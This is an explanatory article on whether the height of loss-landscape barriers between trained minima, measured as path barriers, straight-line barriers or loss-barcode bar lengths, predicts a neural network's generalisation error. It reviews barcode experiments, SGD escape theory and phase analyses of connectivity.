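# Does the height of the barrier between minima predict a trained network's generalisation error?

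## Minima, barriers and generalisation error

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps to bring the network's outputs on a fixed set of examples, the training set, closer to the known answers. The goal is for the network to perform well on examples outside the training set, an ability called generalisation. Two networks that do equally well on the training set can differ widely in how well they generalise.

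Researchers have long looked for signs of how well a network will generalise in the geometry of the training problem. One candidate is how quickly performance worsens after small changes to a trained network's weights. Another is how much performance must worsen on the way from one trained network to another, which is roughly what "barrier" means here. Researchers disagree about whether high barriers go with poor generalisation, partly because they use the term for at least three different quantities.

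### Training loss and test error

For a single example, a loss function ℓ gives a number that is small when the network's output is close to the right answer. In classification the usual choice is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. The training loss is the average of these numbers over the n training examples. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, a review of the physics-inspired theory of the field, use the standard form, which in slightly simplified notation is

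L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

Here θ is the list of all the weights, xᵢ is an example, yᵢ is its correct label, and f is the function that the network computes. Many training runs also add weight decay, a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. In *Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes*, Yang, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2021) include this penalty in the function they minimise.

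The test loss is the same average over a test set, which contains examples from the same source that are not used in training. The test error is the fraction of test examples that the network labels wrongly, and accuracy is one minus the error. Nobody can measure the generalisation error, which is the error on all possible new data, so the test error is used to estimate it. The generalisation gap is the generalisation error minus the training error.

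One network can have a smaller gap between training and test error than another but a higher test error. In *Landscaper*, Chen, Hadler and colleagues (2026) trained three image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The first made five passes through 5,000 images, with strong regularisation to limit overfitting, and reached 54.8% training accuracy and 48.9% test accuracy. The second had the full training set and reached 98.6% and 87.9%. The third made 200 passes through only 1,000 images and reached 100% and 55.3%. The gaps are 5.9, 10.7 and 44.7 percentage points, so the network with the smallest gap has the lowest test accuracy. Once the training error is zero, though, the gap equals the test error, so the distinction hardly matters for networks that fit their data almost perfectly.

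For those networks the training loss is a poor guide to generalisation error. If a classifier already labels every training image correctly, multiplying its final scores by a constant greater than one pushes the probabilities of the correct labels towards one. This lowers the cross-entropy without changing the label assigned to any image, including images outside the training set. The network that memorised 1,000 images had too little data, which no doubt explains much of its failure, but networks trained on equal amounts of data can also differ in test accuracy when their training losses are all close to zero. In *Loss Barcode*, Barannikov, Voronkova and colleagues (2020) trained one architecture to nearly zero loss under two learning-rate schedules and got mean CIFAR-10 test accuracies of 72.66% and 80.64%.

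A network with a lower training loss can have a higher test loss. Yu and Morozov (2026), in *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, trained four small networks on images of handwritten digits, using two optimisers. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each update from a small random batch of examples. Their quasi-Newton method used the whole training set and an estimate of the loss's curvature. The quasi-Newton runs reached considerably lower training losses on all four networks. When training stopped early, their test losses were comparable with those of SGD, but in three of the four networks the test loss rose sharply if training continued.

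### The loss surface

If the architecture and training set are fixed, each setting of the weights has a training loss, which can be treated as a height. These heights form the loss surface, or loss landscape. It has one horizontal dimension for every weight, or about a million for one of the networks examined in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues, 2018).

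A minimum is a weight setting from which no small change lowers the loss. In practice, the word is used for the point where training stopped, which may not be a minimum in the strict sense. According to Huang and Deng, when a network has far more weights than it needs, the lowest points of its loss typically form connected sets, so it is better to treat each set as one minimum, like a level valley floor, than to picture a pit with a single lowest point.

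Sharpness measures how fast the loss rises around a minimum. The slope there is zero, so the rise depends on the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss:

L(θ + v) ≈ L(θ) + ½ vᵀHv

for a small step v. The largest eigenvalue of H is the curvature in the steepest direction, and this is the number most often reported as sharpness. If it equals 100, a step of length 0.1 in that direction raises the loss by about ½ × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5. Trained networks usually have a few large eigenvalues and a great mass of them near zero, which means that the surface is steep in a few directions and almost level in the rest. Flatness is low sharpness.

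Local measurements such as curvature do not reveal the height of the barriers around a minimum, because two minima with the same curvature can lie behind barriers of very different height. Describing the barriers requires the sublevel set at height c, which contains every weight setting with loss at most c. This set can be pictured as the part of the landscape under water when water has risen everywhere to level c. As c increases, a new pool appears whenever the water reaches the bottom of another minimum, and the pools grow and merge. Two separate pools first touch at a saddle, the highest point on the lowest route between their minima. Geniesse, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Visualizing Loss Functions as Topological Landscape Profiles*, use a branching diagram called a merge tree to record the order in which the pools merge.

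In this picture, basin depth is the height from a minimum to the first saddle where its pool meets another. It is easy to confuse with bar length, but the two can differ greatly.

### Path barrier, straight-line barrier and bar length

The path barrier between two minima is how far the loss must rise above them on the best possible path. Baturin (2026), in *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks*, gives a definition that amounts to

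path barrier(θ₁, θ₂) = min over paths γ [ max over t L(γ(t)) ] − max{ L(θ₁), L(θ₂) }

where γ is a continuous path from θ₁ to θ₂ and t marks the position along it. Only the highest point of a path counts, and its length is irrelevant. A useful rule follows, which Draxler and colleagues exploit: if somebody knows a path from A to B and one from B to C, joining them gives a path from A to C whose highest point is the higher of the two.

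Nobody can search all paths through a space of a million dimensions, so researchers start with one path, usually a straight one, and bend it until the highest loss along it stops falling. The result is an upper bound on the true saddle height, so a high reported barrier can mean a high ridge or a failed search for a lower path. Papers also define barrier height differently. Yu and Morozov report the highest loss on the path and subtract nothing. Yang and colleagues subtract the highest loss from the average loss at the two ends, so barriers are negative numbers in their tables.

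The straight-line barrier does away with the search. It comes from Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, who measured it in classification error. The version in terms of loss, as Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, state it, is

straight-line barrier(θ₁, θ₂) = max over 0 ≤ λ ≤ 1 of L( (1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂ ) − ½ ( L(θ₁) + L(θ₂) )

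At λ = ½, each weight is the average of the corresponding weights in the two networks. Another version of the barrier, used for instance in *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025), subtracts a weighted average of the two end losses, which shifts from one to the other as λ changes. This gives the same barrier as subtracting their plain average when the ends have equal loss, but the two can differ otherwise. If the loss falls steadily from 0.4 to 0 along the segment, subtracting the plain average gives a barrier of 0.2, while subtracting the weighted average gives zero. Under either version, the straight-line barrier is never smaller than the path barrier, because the straight segment is one of the available paths.

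Two networks are mode connected if some path between them has a barrier near zero, and linearly mode connected if the straight line between them does. Frankle and colleagues set the threshold for "near zero" at a rise of two percentage points in error.

Bar length starts from one minimum p and leaves the destination open. It is how far the loss must rise before a path from p can reach any point lower than p. In symbols, following *Loss Barcode*,

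bar length(p) = min over paths γ [ max over t L(γ(t)) ] − L(p), where γ starts at p and ends at a point with loss below L(p)

The barrier height of a minimum p is the smallest barrier on any path from p to a minimum with lower loss. The loss barcode has one bar for each minimum, running from the loss at that minimum up to its saddle height.

A path barrier or a straight-line barrier is measured between two networks and has the same value in both directions, so it cannot show which network generalises better. Of the three measures, only bar length is defined for a single network.

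### Three minima in a row

Suppose three minima A, B and C lie in a row and have losses of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.04. The saddle between A and B has a loss of 0.30, and the one between B and C has a loss of 0.10. As water rises through this landscape, pools appear at A when the level reaches 0.02, at C when it reaches 0.04 and at B when it reaches 0.05.

The pools of B and C meet at 0.10. *Barcodes as summary of loss function's topology* (Barannikov, Korotin and colleagues, 2019) gives the rule that when two pools meet, the bar of the higher minimum ends and the merged pool continues under the lower one. B is higher than C, so its bar runs from 0.05 to 0.10 and has length 0.05. A path from B to the lower minimum C needs to climb only to 0.10. A path from C to a lower minimum must climb to 0.30, where C's pool, which now includes B, meets A's. C's bar ends there, with length 0.30 − 0.04 = 0.26.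 A is the lowest minimum, so its bar never ends.

| Minimum | Loss | Basin depth | Bar ends at | Bar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.28 | never | infinite |
| B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.26 |

Minimum C shows why basin depth differs from bar length. The first saddle is only 0.06 above C, but crossing it leads to B, which is no lower than C.

The lowest minimum, A, has an infinite bar, which is a problem for predicting test error from bar length. If longer bars indicated higher test error, A should have the highest, yet the same ridge separates A from C whichever minimum one starts from. In any batch of trained networks, the one with the lowest training loss will be in A's position.

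The scores of individual minima are also sensitive to small changes in loss. If B drops from 0.05 to 0.035 and nothing else changes, C becomes the higher of the two when their pools meet, so C's bar shrinks to 0.06 and B's grows to 0.265. The collection of bars hardly changes, but the long bar now belongs to B instead of C. Among networks with training loss close to zero, a slightly longer training run could be enough to decide which is lower.

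### Ranking minima, architectures and recipes

People who ask whether barriers predict generalisation may have any of three questions in mind.

The narrowest version of the question concerns minima of one network. Suppose ten networks have the same architecture, training set and training recipe (learning rate, batch size, weight decay, number of passes), and differ only in the random numbers that set their starting weights and the order of the examples. Does the network with the longest bar have the highest test error? If so, the loss surface would contain information about a network that its recipe does not.

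Comparing architectures raises a separate problem, because each architecture has its own loss surface with its own number of dimensions. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) concludes that sharpness has no meaningful interpretation across architectures or tasks, and the same concern probably applies to barrier heights.

The training recipe can also vary while the architecture and data stay fixed. The loss surface then stays the same unless weight decay changes, but the recipe affects where on the surface a run ends up. Yu and Morozov compared optimisers in this way and found lower barriers between SGD solutions than between quasi-Newton solutions in three of their four networks. This result is compatible with barriers affecting generalisation, but it is equally compatible with the recipe lowering the barriers and the test error separately. In the second case, knowing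 the barrier height would not improve a prediction of test error for someone who already knew the recipe.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. *Position* (2025), a critique of generalisation measures, cites large comparisons in which no single measure explained generalisation under every kind of change to the training set-up.

The main views on barriers differ partly in which question they address. In *Loss Barcode*, Barannikov and colleagues compare both training recipes and architectures, and hold that long bars, which represent high barriers, can mark minima that generalise badly. Yang and colleagues look at the whole loss landscape and associate the best test accuracy with several properties, including good connections between trained networks. An older school, dating to a 1997 paper by Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, focuses on the shape of the minimum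 itself, which *SAM-on-the-Curve* (2026) counts among the strongest predictors of test performance. Draxler and colleagues found almost no barriers once they allowed curved paths, and later work removed many straight-line barriers too, by renumbering neurons or using wider networks. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) did find barriers between text classifiers that differed only in their random seed, and interpreted them as boundaries between networks that had learned different rules for the same task.

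## The view that high barriers mark minima that generalise badly

Serguei Barannikov, Daria Voronkova, Evgeny Burnaev and colleagues have argued since 2019 that networks behind high barriers tend to do worse on new data. They measure the barrier by bar length, which they can estimate from the training set alone. If they are right, people could choose between trained networks without setting aside test examples.

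The claim first appeared as a two-sentence remark in *Barcodes as summary of loss function's topology*, where Barannikov and colleagues studied regression networks with at most seven hidden neurons. They wrote that some further experiments had shown a correlation between bar height and generalisation error among groups of minima with the same loss. They gave no numbers for those experiments and restricted the conclusion to "certain mild conditions". A year later, *Topological Obstructions in Neural Networks' Learning* (Barannikov, Voronkova and colleagues, 2020) supplied numbers. The group has since revised that paper and renamed it *Loss Barcode*. The journal version appeared in the *Doklady* of the Russian Academy of Sciences in 2025, and the latest revision dates from March 2026.

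### Computing the bars

The 2019 method scatters points across the space of weights, links each point to its near neighbours, and adds the points in order of increasing loss, recording where separate clusters merge. Barannikov and colleagues tested it in up to 15 dimensions. A network with 195,000 weights is far out of its reach, because no affordable number of points would fill the space. The later papers therefore start from minima that training has found and search only for routes between them:

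1. Train the same architecture several times from different random starting weights, and note each network's final training loss.
2. Take one network, p, and connect it to every network with a lower training loss, at first by a straight line through weight space.
3. Push each path downhill, sideways to its own direction. At every point on the path, compute the gradient of the loss, remove the part that lies along the path, and move the point by what remains.
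4. When a path stops improving, record the highest loss on it.
5. Keep the lowest of these maxima. The bar of p runs from the loss at p up to this value.

The sideways rule in step 3 keeps points on the ridge between the two valleys. If points followed the full gradient, they would slide along the path into the valleys at either end. In the 2020 version, Barannikov and colleagues used 19 points per path and, every 25 passes through the data, inserted new points wherever neighbouring ones had drifted apart. For the revised version of their main test, they switched to a simpler path from work by Timur Garipov and colleagues, which has two straight pieces joined at a bend, and training moves only the bend.

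Suppose three networks P, Q and R end with training losses of 0.010, 0.012 and 0.015. The finished paths peak at 0.08 between P and Q, 0.05 between P and R, and 0.06 between Q and R. No network has a lower loss than P, so P's bar is infinite. R's lowest path to a network with lower loss is the one to P, so its bar runs from 0.015 to 0.05, a length of 0.035. Only P has a lower loss than Q, so Q's bar runs from 0.012 to 0.08, a length of 0.068. However, the route from Q to P through R peaks at only 0.06. The algorithm ignores detours through networks with higher loss, so it can overstate a bar even when every path search has succeeded.

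Optimising one path takes about as long as training one network, and k networks have k(k − 1)/2 pairs. Eight networks need 28 paths, so training the networks and optimising the paths takes about as long as 36 training runs. Barannikov and colleagues called the process "very computationally costly" in 2020. They are more optimistic in *Loss Barcode*, where a few networks are enough because adding more to a sample changed the bars little. They computed a barcode for five networks of about 17 million weights each, which takes about 15 training runs by the same count. Even so, the bars are mainly of theoretical interest, because somebody who only wants to pick a good network would do better to hold back a few thousand images and test on them.

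The group also condenses a barcode into one number, the TO-score (for "topological obstructions"). It is the distance between the network's barcode and that of an ideal surface with a single minimum at the same lowest loss. With the distance they use, this equals the longest finite bar divided by √2. For the row of minima A, B and C in the previous section, whose finite bars have lengths 0.05 and 0.26, the TO-score is about 0.18. Each kind of saddle also has its own barcode and score. Barannikov and colleagues prove that if all these scores are zero, some arbitrarily small change to the loss, followed by a smooth change of coordinates, turns the surface into a convex bowl. A TO-score describes a whole loss surface, so it can be used to compare architectures, as the group does with networks of different depth, but not to rank two minima on one surface.

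### Constant and annealed learning rates

The main evidence that long bars go with poor generalisation is the learning-rate experiment mentioned in the previous section, which Barannikov and colleagues ran on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. They used a small ResNet, an image network in which shortcuts carry a layer's input past the layer, with 195,000 weights. On each dataset they trained eight networks with a small constant learning rate and eight with an annealed rate, which starts high and falls during training. The design comes from Yuanzhi Li, Colin Wei and Tengyu Ma, who found in 2019 that a small constant rate gives lower test accuracy. Barannikov's group therefore knew in advance that the accuracies would differ, and wanted to see whether the bars would differ too.

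All the networks used batches of 256 images. The constant learning rate was 0.0001. On CIFAR-10, the annealed rate stayed at 0.01 for 10 passes through the data, fell steadily to 0.0001 by the 80th pass, and remained there until the 300th. On SVHN, it began at 0.05 and reached 0.0001 at the 100th and last pass. The constant-rate networks learned slowly and needed 4,500 passes on CIFAR-10 and 1,500 on SVHN.

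| Data | Version | Learning rate | Training loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2020 | constant | 0.009 | 67.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2020 | annealed | 0.002 | 75.74% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2026 | constant | 0.049 | 72.66% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2026 | annealed | 0.049 | 80.64% |
| SVHN | 2020 | constant | 0.008 | 88.12% |
| SVHN | 2020 | annealed | 0.001 | 93.29% |
| SVHN | 2026 | constant | 0.006 | 89.99% |
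| SVHN | 2026 | annealed | 0.003 | 94.22% |

(For the annealed CIFAR-10 networks of 2026, the paper has 80.64% in its text and 80.83% in a table. Nothing hangs on the difference.)

The constant-rate networks always had the higher saddles, on both collections and in both versions of the paper. Barannikov and colleagues conclude that bars can reveal differences in generalisation between networks with nearly the same training loss, and they recommend choosing the model with the lower barcode.

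The two versions have different weaknesses. In 2020, the constant-rate networks had training losses more than four times as high as the other group's on CIFAR-10 and eight times as high on SVHN, so the training loss alone was enough to tell the groups apart, without a barcode. For the revision, the researchers added weight decay and tripled the length of the constant-rate runs on CIFAR-10. This brought the mean losses on CIFAR-10 to 0.0493 and 0.0487, which is a fair match, but on SVHN one is still nearly twice the other.

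The revision also dropped the paths between groups. In 2020, Barannikov and colleagues optimised 28 paths within each group and 64 from the constant-rate networks to the annealed ones. In 2026 they report only the 28 paths within each group, so they compute each group's barcode without the other group. But a bar measures how far the loss must rise before a path from the minimum reaches any point of lower loss, including a network in the other group. Leaving out possible destinations can therefore lengthen a bar but never shorten it. Suppose a fourth network, trained with another recipe, joins P, Q and R, and has a loss of 0.011 and a path to Q that peaks at 0.03. Q's bar shrinks from 0.068 to 0.018, although Q has not changed.

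This matters most on CIFAR-10, because the training losses there match so well. The constant-rate networks vary more in loss than the annealed ones (standard deviations of 0.0069 and 0.0012), so several of them probably lie above some annealed network. If low paths lead from these networks to the annealed ones, their true bars are short and the 2026 barcode does not show this. The 2020 result is some reassurance, since the constant-rate networks kept their higher saddles when paths between the groups were available, but the losses in that version were not matched. Running the 64 missing paths on the 2026 CIFAR-10 networks would settle the matter.

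Because the 2026 test uses separate barcodes, each bar depends on how easily one network connects to others trained in the same way, so a long bar may reflect those other networks as much as the network itself. There are also two infinite bars, one for the network with the lowest loss in each group, whereas a joint barcode would have one.

The path search may have favoured the annealed networks. The researchers trained the bend of every path with the annealed schedule, whichever networks the path joined. A bend trained this way presumably ends up in the same sort of region as annealed networks, and may connect to them more easily than to constant-rate networks. Nobody seems to have repeated the search with bends trained at the constant rate.

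Barannikov and colleagues themselves concede that when a network has many more weights than training examples, any two minima can in principle be joined by a curve of arbitrarily low loss. The true bars of such a network would be close to zero. But if a minimum is badly placed, finding the curve may take an arbitrarily large amount of computation, and they ran into this with constant-rate networks in some of their CIFAR-10 experiments. So some of their long bars may come from failed searches rather than high barriers. The length of such a bar could still be useful to know, but it depends on the search method and how long it is run.

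The experiment also provides no evidence that bar length predicts accuracy within a group. The paper does not report whether the networks with longer bars in a group were less accurate, and this would be hard to tell with seven finite bars per group and so little variation in accuracy. The standard deviations within groups run from about 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points, whereas the gap between the groups is eight points on CIFAR-10 and four on SVHN. The experiment therefore amounts to two comparisons between training recipes, one for each dataset, and in both the learning-rate schedule might have produced the long bars and the poor accuracy independently.

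Barannikov and colleagues word their finding more carefully than their recommendation. In the abstracts of both versions, they write that bar length and generalisation error are connected "in certain situations". In 2020 they were more specific, and described the correlation as one between a minimum and others "obtained using other optimization parameters". That is a fair description of the experiment, but it gives no grounds for choosing between two networks trained in the same way.

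### Are solutions behind low barriers interchangeable?

A correlation found in two comparisons would be more convincing if there were a good reason to expect it, and the 2019 paper comes close to giving one. Barannikov and colleagues argue that if all the bars are short, a path of low loss joins any two minima. One network's predictions can then change continuously into the other's without the loss ever becoming high, "implying that their predictions are somehow equivalent".

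However, the loss along the path is the training loss. If it stays near zero, the network's outputs stay close to the right answers on the training examples, but its outputs for other inputs can still be far off. Suppose a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the right answer is always x₁, and x₂ is zero in every example of a small training set. The settings (1, 0) and (1, 5) both have zero training loss, as does every point on the straight line between them, so there is no barrier. For a new example with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, the first setting gives the correct answer, 1, and the second gives 6.

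Even if low barriers did make solutions equivalent, they could all be equally bad. To predict test error from bar length, one would need a reason why the solutions behind high barriers should be the worse ones, and equivalence does not supply it. The CIFAR-10 data do not fit the argument especially well either. The eight constant-rate networks had high barriers between them, yet their accuracies agreed to within about a percentage point. (They may have made different mistakes, of course. Accuracy alone would not show that.)

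### How noisy training leaves a minimum

The group also describes bar length as a measure of how hard a minimum is to escape. In a small experiment in *Loss Barcode*, they ran gradient descent on degree-six polynomials in one variable. They varied the length of a local minimum's bar while holding the loss and its first five derivatives at that minimum fixed. The smallest learning rate at which the descent escaped grew almost in proportion to bar length. Nobody could have predicted this from the curvature at the minimum, which stayed the same.

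The random batches in SGD make real training noisy. The usual starting point for noisy escape is a law from chemistry, associated with Svante Arrhenius and Hendrik Kramers, under which a system with noise of strength D gets over a barrier of height ΔL at a rate

rate ∝ exp( −ΔL / D )

Barannikov and colleagues point out that the barriers in the mathematical theory of this law are exactly the bar lengths. This makes sense, because crossing the nearest saddle may not lead to a lower minimum, as with minimum C in the previous section.

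For example, with noise of strength 0.01, the escape rates over barriers of 0.05 and 0.10 are proportional to exp(−5) ≈ 0.0067 and exp(−10) ≈ 0.000045. Halving the barrier therefore makes escape about 148 times as fast. If the time unit is chosen so that the average escape takes exp(ΔL/D) units, a run takes on average about 148 units to cross the lower barrier and about 22,000 to cross the higher one. After 5,000 units, a run behind the lower barrier has almost certainly left, while a run behind the higher one has about a 20% chance of having left.

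More generally, a run of length t has had time to move from most minima whose bars are shorter than about D ln t to lower ones. That threshold is 0.085 when D = 0.01 and t = 5,000, and doubling the noise raises it to 0.17. Noisier training should therefore end in minima with longer bars. High learning rates and small batches make training noisier, and many researchers think that noise improves generalisation. By this reasoning, long bars should go with good test accuracy, which is the opposite of what the group claims.

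It is also the opposite of what they measured. The annealed networks began with a learning rate 100 times the constant rate on CIFAR-10 and 500 times on SVHN, at the same batch size, so they had much more noise early in training. They should therefore have had longer bars than the constant-rate networks, but their bars were shorter.

Treating long bars as traps does not support the group's view. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) applies the same law to SGD and concludes that a barrier large compared with the noise can hold a run in a poor basin for an extremely long time. But a poor basin here is one with a high training loss. In the 2026 CIFAR-10 comparison the training losses were equal, so getting trapped above the lowest loss does not explain why one group generalised worse.

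The better response is that the simple law describes SGD poorly. Much later theory tries to correct it, and the corrections mostly make barrier height less important.

Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics*, give a formula for where a run ends up if it has long enough to move back and forth between two connected valleys. The probability of finding it in a valley is proportional to the average time it takes to escape from there. In the long run, the height of the ridge between the valleys has no effect on this probability, so the formula does not support the idea that runs collect behind high barriers. Two neighbouring valleys share one ridge, so if the barrier is 0.10 from one side and 0.05 from the other, the first valley must be 0.05 deeper. Under the simple law, with equal curvatures and noise of 0.01, a run spends 99.3% of its time in the deeper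 valley. Raising the ridge does not change this figure, because leaving and returning slow down by the same factor. The ridge's height does matter in runs too short to reach this long-run balance, which probably include most real training.

The noise in SGD also differs from the noise in the simple law. Xie and colleagues show that near a minimum it is roughly proportional to the Hessian divided by the batch size, so it is strong in steep directions and almost absent in flat ones. They derive an average escape time of

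τ = (2π / |H_b|) exp[ (2BΔL / η) ( s/H_a + (1 − s)/|H_b| ) ]

where B is the batch size, η is the learning rate, H_a and H_b are the curvatures at the minimum and at the saddle in the direction of escape, and s is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the path. The barrier is still in the exponent, but now it is divided by curvature. With B = 100, η = 0.1, s = ½ and a barrier of 0.05, the term for the minimum is 5 if the curvature there is 10, and 2.5 if it is 20. If everything else is equal, a run stays about 12 times as long in the flatter minimum. Doubling the barrier raises that factor to about 148. A high ridge therefore makes the difference between flat and sharp minima count for more.

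This could reconcile the theory with the CIFAR-10 result. If a minimum is flat enough, a low barrier can keep a noisy training run from escaping as well as a high barrier around a sharper minimum. The annealed networks may have ended in flat minima with low barriers, and the constant-rate networks in sharp minima with high ones. This is a guess, because the papers on the barcode report no curvatures for these networks, but it would be easy to check.

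Xie and colleagues tested their formula by simulating each escape 100 times, on a standard test function with ten variables and on very small networks, mostly two layers deep and ten neurons wide, with tabular data as input. The logarithm of the escape rate changed with curvature, batch size and learning rate as predicted. They varied the curvature by rescaling the weights, a clean method that doesn't show how curvature and barriers vary together among minima that training finds. The direction of the effect is the same in more recent theory. *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) analyses a model with one flat and one sharp valley, and finds that SGD noise in effect deepens the flat one and raises the floor of the sharp one. Huang and Deng, reviewing the field in November 2026, also conclude that SGD leaves a sharp minimum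 much faster than a flat valley of the same depth.

Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021) argue in *Power-law escape rate of SGD* that, for networks trained with squared error, the noise is proportional to the loss, because gradients vary little between batches when the network fits almost every example. The escape rate then depends on the ratio of the loss at the saddle to the loss at the minimum, raised to a negative power, rather than on the difference between them. Suppose the losses at two minima are 0.01 and 0.05, and both barriers are 0.05 high. The saddles are at 0.06 and 0.10, so the ratios are 6 and 2. If the power is −5 and the two minima are otherwise alike, escape from the lower minimum is 3⁵ = 243 times slower, even though the bars have the same length. As the loss at a minimum approaches zero, the ratio grows without limit and the escape rate approaches zero. Mori and colleagues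 find signs that the noise is also proportional to the loss under cross-entropy, which the CIFAR-10 networks used. If so, bar length alone is a poor guide to how long a well-trained network would stay at its minimum.

SGD may not leave a minimum by the lowest route. Xie and colleagues note that SGD hardly spreads along the nearly level paths that Draxler and colleagues found between minima, because its noise is almost zero in flat directions. In Xie and colleagues' account, the escapes that matter go over higher saddles. A barcode records the lowest saddle on any route, which SGD might practically never use.

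Researchers also disagree about the shape of the noise. All the formulas above assume that it is roughly Gaussian, so very large jumps practically never happen. *Convergence, Sticking and Escape* (2025) notes that SGD with Gaussian noise takes exponentially long to leave any minimum, which has led to a belief that SGD succeeds because its noise is heavy-tailed, with occasional large jumps. Under one such model, sharp minima disappear from the training path, leaving only flat ones. Xie and colleagues reply that the noise looks heavy-tailed only when it is pooled across weights, and looks close to Gaussian when compared across batches of more than about 16 examples.

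Two more recent papers suggest that the height of the loss barrier may be a small part of what keeps a network in a minimum. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) measures escape times in linear networks, which have no nonlinear step between layers. The times fit the Arrhenius law closely, with an R² of 0.991, but the barrier that fits them is about 50 times the actual rise in loss. The paper attributes the difference to entropy, meaning how much room the loss surface leaves around the minimum and the saddle in the other directions. Linear networks are a special case, and the factor of 50 may not hold for other networks. In this case, though, ranking minima by bar length alone would ignore nearly all of the effective barrier.

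Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, found something similar in ordinary image networks. They joined ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 by paths with no loss barrier, and found that the curvature rose sharply between the ends. They then placed networks partway along such a path and trained them with SGD, putting them back on the path after every 15 steps. The networks drifted back to the nearest end, faster with smaller batches and higher learning rates, and close to that end they kept moving towards it even where the loss rose slightly. This happens because random steps raise the loss more across a narrow valley than across a wide one, which amounts to a force towards the wide part.

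Di Carlo and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that paths of low loss may connect networks that generalise well to overfitted ones, and that rising curvature along those paths may keep training from crossing between them. If they are right, training stays at some good networks because of a barrier that a loss barcode cannot detect, and the loss barriers between those networks and bad ones could be low, giving short bars.

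## The view that well-connected loss landscapes go with low test error

A loss barcode gives each minimum its own bar, whereas Yang and colleagues consider the loss landscape as a whole. They claim that test accuracy is highest when low-loss paths connect the solutions that training finds from different random starts, provided that the solutions lie in flat regions and the networks produce similar outputs. In their account, connections should matter because they let training move around the landscape without getting stuck at a saddle or in a bad minimum. This kind of measurement describes a combination of architecture, data and training recipe, so it cannot be used to rank two networks that share all three.

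### Load and temperature

Yang and colleagues trained thousands of networks and varied two kinds of setting, load-like and temperature-like, whose names are borrowed from statistical physics. Load-like settings determine how hard the data are for the network to fit. They include the network's width, the number of training examples, and the share of examples with deliberately wrong labels. Changing any of these changes the loss surface. Temperature-like settings are batch size, learning rate and weight decay. They mainly affect how noisy training is, and so which parts of the surface it reaches.

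The standard experiment used ResNet-18 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 across a grid of widths and batch sizes, with a fixed learning rate of 0.05. It included three measurements of the trained networks, and every result is an average over five runs.

For sharpness they used the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian and its trace, which is the sum of all the eigenvalues.

For connectivity they joined two networks by a curve with one movable bend, trained the bend to lower the average loss along the curve, and computed

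mc = ½ ( E(θ₁) + E(θ₂) ) − E( γ(t*) )

Here E is the training error in per cent, γ is the curve, and t* is the point, of five tested on the curve, where the error differs most from the average error of the two ends. If the ends have errors of 0% and 2% and the curve reaches 21% at t*, mc is −20, which indicates a barrier. If both ends have an error of 30% and the curve dips to 10% at t*, mc is +20, which means training stopped well short of a minimum at both ends.

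For similarity they used centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each network, one takes the outputs on m inputs and fills an m × m table K with the inner products of every pair of outputs. The table records which inputs the network treats alike. CKA then compares the tables of two networks:

CKA = tr(KHK′H) / √( tr(KHKH) · tr(K′HK′H) )

where H is a matrix that subtracts averages. A value of 1 means that both networks treat the same inputs as alike, to the same degree. Networks that fit the training images perfectly agree on them trivially, so Yang and colleagues used 640 blends of two training images each.

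The measurements divide the grid into regions, which they call phases:

| Phase | Where it occurs | Training loss and sharpness | Connectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | narrow networks, small batches | high | barrier |
| II | wide networks, small batches | high | positive mc |
| III | narrow networks, large batches | low | barrier |
| IV-A | wide networks, large batches | low | near zero, outputs less similar |
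| IV-B | as IV-A, but wider or with somewhat noisier training | low | near zero, outputs more similar |

Test accuracy was highest in phase IV-B. Sharpness alone would not have identified this phase, because phases III and IV-A have almost the same Hessian eigenvalues and phase III has lower accuracy. Yang and colleagues also found the best accuracy together with good connectivity, similar outputs and flat minima when they let the learning rate fall during training or varied weight decay instead of batch size. The same was true when they switched to SVHN, CIFAR-100 (a version of CIFAR with 100 classes) or another image architecture.

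The barriers are probably not caused by failed searches for a low-loss path. Yang and colleagues tried three learning rates for the curve and gave it a second movable bend, and the map of barriers barely changed. However, all these curves are simple, and testing five points along a curve can miss a narrow peak in the loss.

### Width, wrong labels and more data

It is less clear that connectivity helps predict accuracy once the network's width is known. In the individual curves that Yang and colleagues plot for the standard experiment, barriers appear only at the three narrowest widths. Wide networks have barriers near zero and are more accurate, so one could have predicted much of the pattern from width alone. Yang and colleagues did not test whether connectivity still predicts accuracy among networks of equal width.

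Their experiment with wrong labels is more impressive. They mislabelled between 2.5% and 60% of the training images. The Hessian hardly changed, so some networks that generalised badly lay in very flat regions. Connectivity and output similarity both got worse as the share of wrong labels rose. Someone who did not know how clean a dataset was could learn something from the barriers that they could not learn from sharpness.

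But barriers did not predict test error when the amount of training data varied. Going from 5,000 training images to 50,000 raised test accuracy, as expected, but it also worsened connectivity and increased sharpness. Only the similarity of outputs changed in the direction that would indicate better test accuracy. If connectivity were a general sign of low test error, the networks trained on 5,000 images should have had the lower test error.

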